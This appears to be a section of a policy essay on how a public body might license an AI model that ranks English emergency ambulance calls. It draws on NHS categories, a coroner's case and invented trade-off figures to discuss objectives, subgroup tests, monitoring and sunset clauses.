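The AI Act does not apply in England, where a national committee already approves the ranking of emergency calls. A call handler asks scripted questions, which lead to a code. A national table then assigns each code to a category. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) sets these response times:

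| Category | Average | Nine in ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2, emergency | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3, urgent | No standard | 120 minutes |
| 4, less urgent | No standard | 180 minutes |

Calls in a fifth category do not initially receive an ambulance, though a clinician may later send one.

The committee is the Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group. NHS England (2024) explained in a letter to a coroner that a clinical coding group reviews the evidence for a change and makes a recommendation. The ambulance services' medical directors endorse the clinical reasoning, and the advisory group considers the change and monitors it afterwards. This process is mainly clinical, and of the five designs it is closest to the expert agency.

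The categories date from a decision by NHS England's board. Before then, ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "red" calls within eight minutes. Red calls were nearly half of the total. The other calls had no national target, and some callers, often elderly and frail, waited for hours. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for a private board meeting, proposed the new system after trials covering more than 10 million calls. It recommended "accepting that some patients may wait longer than under the previous system".

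Unions, professional bodies and charities had taken part, and Sheffield University had evaluated the trials, so the board had far better evidence than the American lung board did. But the board met in private when it was asked to accept longer waits for some people. The standards also became looser than those in the paper, which had proposed 36 minutes for nine in ten Category 2 calls and 90 minutes for nine in ten Category 3 calls.

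The committee controls only part of the rule. One of England's two triage systems, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System (AMPDS), belongs to a private company, Priority Dispatch Corp. NHS England decides which category each code receives, while the company decides which questions call handlers ask (NHS England, 2025). The committee can recommend new questions but cannot impose them.

The death of Aran Bradbury in August 2023 shows why this matters. A worker at a drug and alcohol service called 999 because Bradbury might be planning to take his own life and had probably taken drugs. According to the coroner's report, *Aran Bradbury* (Leach, 2024), the details fitted two codes: altered consciousness with a history of mental illness, which led to Category 3, and altered consciousness after taking substances, which led to Category 2. Once the first code applied, the software never considered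 the second. Paramedics arrived two hours after the call, and Bradbury died in hospital four days later.

An audit found that the call handler had followed the system correctly, so better staff training would not have fixed the problem. A subgroup test comparing calls that differed only in whether the patient had a history of mental illness might have revealed it. After the coroner's report, NHS England told services that, until the software changed, they should upgrade such calls by hand if the patient had taken medication or other substances.

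### Filing an ambulance model

Suppose a company offers English ambulance services a model that listens to emergency calls and ranks the waiting patients. The committee's existing procedure is a reasonable starting point, but the model would combine the questions, codes and categories in one system, so the committee would need the power to approve or refuse the whole system.

The filing should begin with the model's objective. A model trained on past categories would repeat mistakes like the one in Bradbury's case, and one that predicts hospital admission could miss people who died at home. The company in this example chooses to predict whether a patient will need life-saving treatment within an hour.

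It must then state its thresholds and the trade-offs they imply. At a threshold of 5 per cent, for example, one missed emergency counts as much as 19 unnecessary fast responses. A committee can debate that ratio more easily than a software setting.

The filing also needs subgroup tests, on ordinary days and on the busiest winter nights. NHS England already expects services to analyse their data by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity. The company should add patients with a history of mental illness and callers who need an interpreter. The filing could follow the format of an NHS Wales review of call codes, which lists each code's current and proposed priority, the number of calls, and how many patients went to hospital or received treatment at the scene. In one entry, dangerous bleeding moved up to the highest priority, and ambulances had taken 129 patients to hospital from 276 such calls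 in one period. The company's filing would also have to show which callers wait longer when others move up.

The company should give any estimate of deaths as a range and explain where the range came from. Simulations can predict waiting times fairly well, but estimating deaths from those times requires further assumptions. According to the 2017 board paper, cardiac arrest was the only diagnosis for which a faster ambulance had been shown to improve the outcome.

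Committee members should then declare any ties to the company or to the owners of the triage systems its model would replace. Company staff could answer questions but not vote. Ambulance services also have a conflict of interest, because moving a call from Category 2 to Category 3 removes the 18-minute target for average response time and triples the time limit for reaching nine in ten calls. A model that downgrades many calls could improve a service's performance figures without getting an ambulance to anyone sooner.

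The committee would publish a plain summary of who gains and who loses, and allow eight weeks for public comment. It would also ask a citizens' panel how much extra risk one group may bear if the change saves more people overall, a question people can answer without technical training.

### Two designs, two decisions

The invented figures below are for a region with 200,000 calls a year, 20,000 of them about people with a history of mental illness. The model ranks these patients lower on average because they needed life-saving treatment less often in the past. The company also tests a safeguard that stops the model from making this group wait longer than it does now.

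| | Present rule | Model | Model with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, history of mental illness | 30 minutes | 39 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average wait, everyone else | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Deaths, history of mental illness | 100 | 112 | 100 |
| Deaths, everyone else | 1,800 | 1,710 | 1,740 |
| Total deaths | 1,900 | 1,822 | 1,840 |

The model adds no ambulances, so it mostly moves waiting time from some people to others. On average, the 20,000 wait nine minutes longer and the other 180,000 patients wait one minute less. Deaths still fall because the model is better at finding the sickest patients among the 180,000.

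An expert agency with a legal duty to minimize deaths would approve the model without the safeguard, because it saves 78 lives a year instead of 60. A stakeholder board with seats for mental health charities might vote ten to five for the safeguard. A legislature that had capped any group's increase in risk at 5 per cent would also reject the model without the safeguard, because it raises deaths in the smaller group by 12 per cent.

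All three decisions can rest on the same evidence. They differ in the weight, *w*, that each body gives to a death the change causes relative to one it prevents. The plain model prevents 90 deaths and causes 12, so its value is 90 − 12*w*. The safeguarded model prevents 60 and causes none, so its value is 60. The two are equal when *w* = 2.5. The safeguarded model is the better choice if causing a death is more than 2.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one.

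de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, defend the principle that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. That supports a weight above 1, but it does not get the board to 2.5. The calculation also takes the present rule as the baseline, and a group has no special claim to keep an advantage that it should never have had. Here the baseline helps the board's case, since Bradbury's death suggests that the present system may already disadvantage people with a history of mental illness.

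The five members who lose the vote should publish a dissent. They could point out that the safeguard results in 18 more deaths a year, and name the evidence that would change their minds, such as proof that the longer waits cause more than 12 deaths. A later board could then check whether that evidence had appeared.

### After the vote

The board's approval should be conditional at first, as it was for the trial of new call codes in the West Midlands. NHS England (2016) made the start of that trial depend on a satisfactory assurance letter. The ambulance service prepared a way to return quickly to the old codes, and the trial had its own review criteria. The ambulance model could run in one region for a year while a similar region keeps the old rule for comparison. NHS England found it hard to draw clear conclusions about the new codes partly because it lacked a consistent comparison.

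Monitoring should concentrate on waiting times, because they would reveal a failed safeguard much sooner than deaths would. If the failure raised deaths in the smaller group from 100 to 112, a year's data from one region would probably not reveal it, because chance alone often moves such a count by ten. With about 1,500 calls from the group every four weeks, and waits that typically vary by 30 minutes from call to call, chance would usually move the average wait by less than a minute. The approval could require the service to switch the model off if any group's average wait rises by more than three minutes compared with the other region.

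The approval should also expire after, say, three years, and the expiry should cover the objective as well as the thresholds. Wales had no sunset clause for its ambulance system, though a clinical group regularly reviewed the table that assigned codes to priorities (NHS Wales, 2022). Those reviews left in place an eight-minute target that dated from 1974, and Wales was the last UK nation to use it before introducing five new categories about half a century later (Swinburn, 2026). Unless the board votes to renew an approval, calls should return to the previous table, so the services must keep that table ready for use.

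An emergency caller can't wait for an appeal panel, so a clinician in the control room has to be able to move a patient up the queue. Afterwards, patients, families and charities should be able to challenge the rule itself and get an answer by a fixed date. English coroners already have a similar power. NHS England had 56 days to reply to Leach's report and replied on the last day.

### Objections to approval in advance

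If the ambulance model works, more people die when it is delayed, as with effective drugs. At 78 fewer deaths a year, a six-month review of the plain model would mean 39 more deaths in one region. Whether the review is justified depends on the chance of a serious fault. Suppose a faulty model would cause 200 extra deaths a year for two years before anyone noticed, and the review has an even chance of catching the fault. If the model is faulty, the review would then prevent 200 deaths on average.

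| Chance of a serious fault | Expected deaths the review prevents | Expected deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40 | 0.8 × 39 = 31 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 | 0.9 × 39 = 35 |

The review is worthwhile in the top row but not in the bottom one. A body should therefore examine a new kind of model at length and a small update quickly. It can also reduce the harm from waiting by running the model alongside the existing system without acting on its output, or by approving a regional trial. Three English services used the new call codes while researchers were still evaluating them.

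Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU already requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gives more time but doesn't solve the problem. The complaint has some force where developers must comply before the standards exist. But late correction also has drawbacks. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that when Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, people who relied on it were distressed. An ambulance service that had retrained its staff around a faulty model would also find it hard to withdraw the model.

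Another objection is that approval shields firms from blame, because a company can tell a court that the state approved its product. In American law, the strength of this protection depends on the statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety. A year later it held that approval of a drug's label does not generally block a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed to create such protection by letting developers use certification by a private body as a defence in injury cases.

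Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing to supplement lawsuits and audits. The law on ambulance models could make the company liable for a false filing or for hiding a fault it later found, and make the board publicly answerable for the choice of weight. Otherwise, when responsibility is divided, each party can easily blame another. After John England died in 2023, a coroner asked whether the triage system could recognize surgical emergencies among callers with abdominal pain. NHS England replied that it would discuss the case and that Priority Dispatch Corp was responsible for the questions.

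The deepest objection is that people's values differ too much for any body to agree on a rule. De Fine Licht and Folland accept that some values have no common scale, and argue that a fair procedure should settle those conflicts. The ambulance case suggests that members need to agree on less than the objection assumes. They disagree about the safeguard only if their values of *w* fall on opposite sides of 2.5. Someone who sets *w* at 3 and someone who sets it at 10 have very different moral views, but both vote for the safeguard.

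Losing a vote does not show people that they were wrong, and people with a history of mental illness could reasonably reject a procedure that gave them no say. But without a vote, the company would still have to set the model's thresholds, and its choice would implicitly give the disputed value a weight that nobody outside the company had seen.
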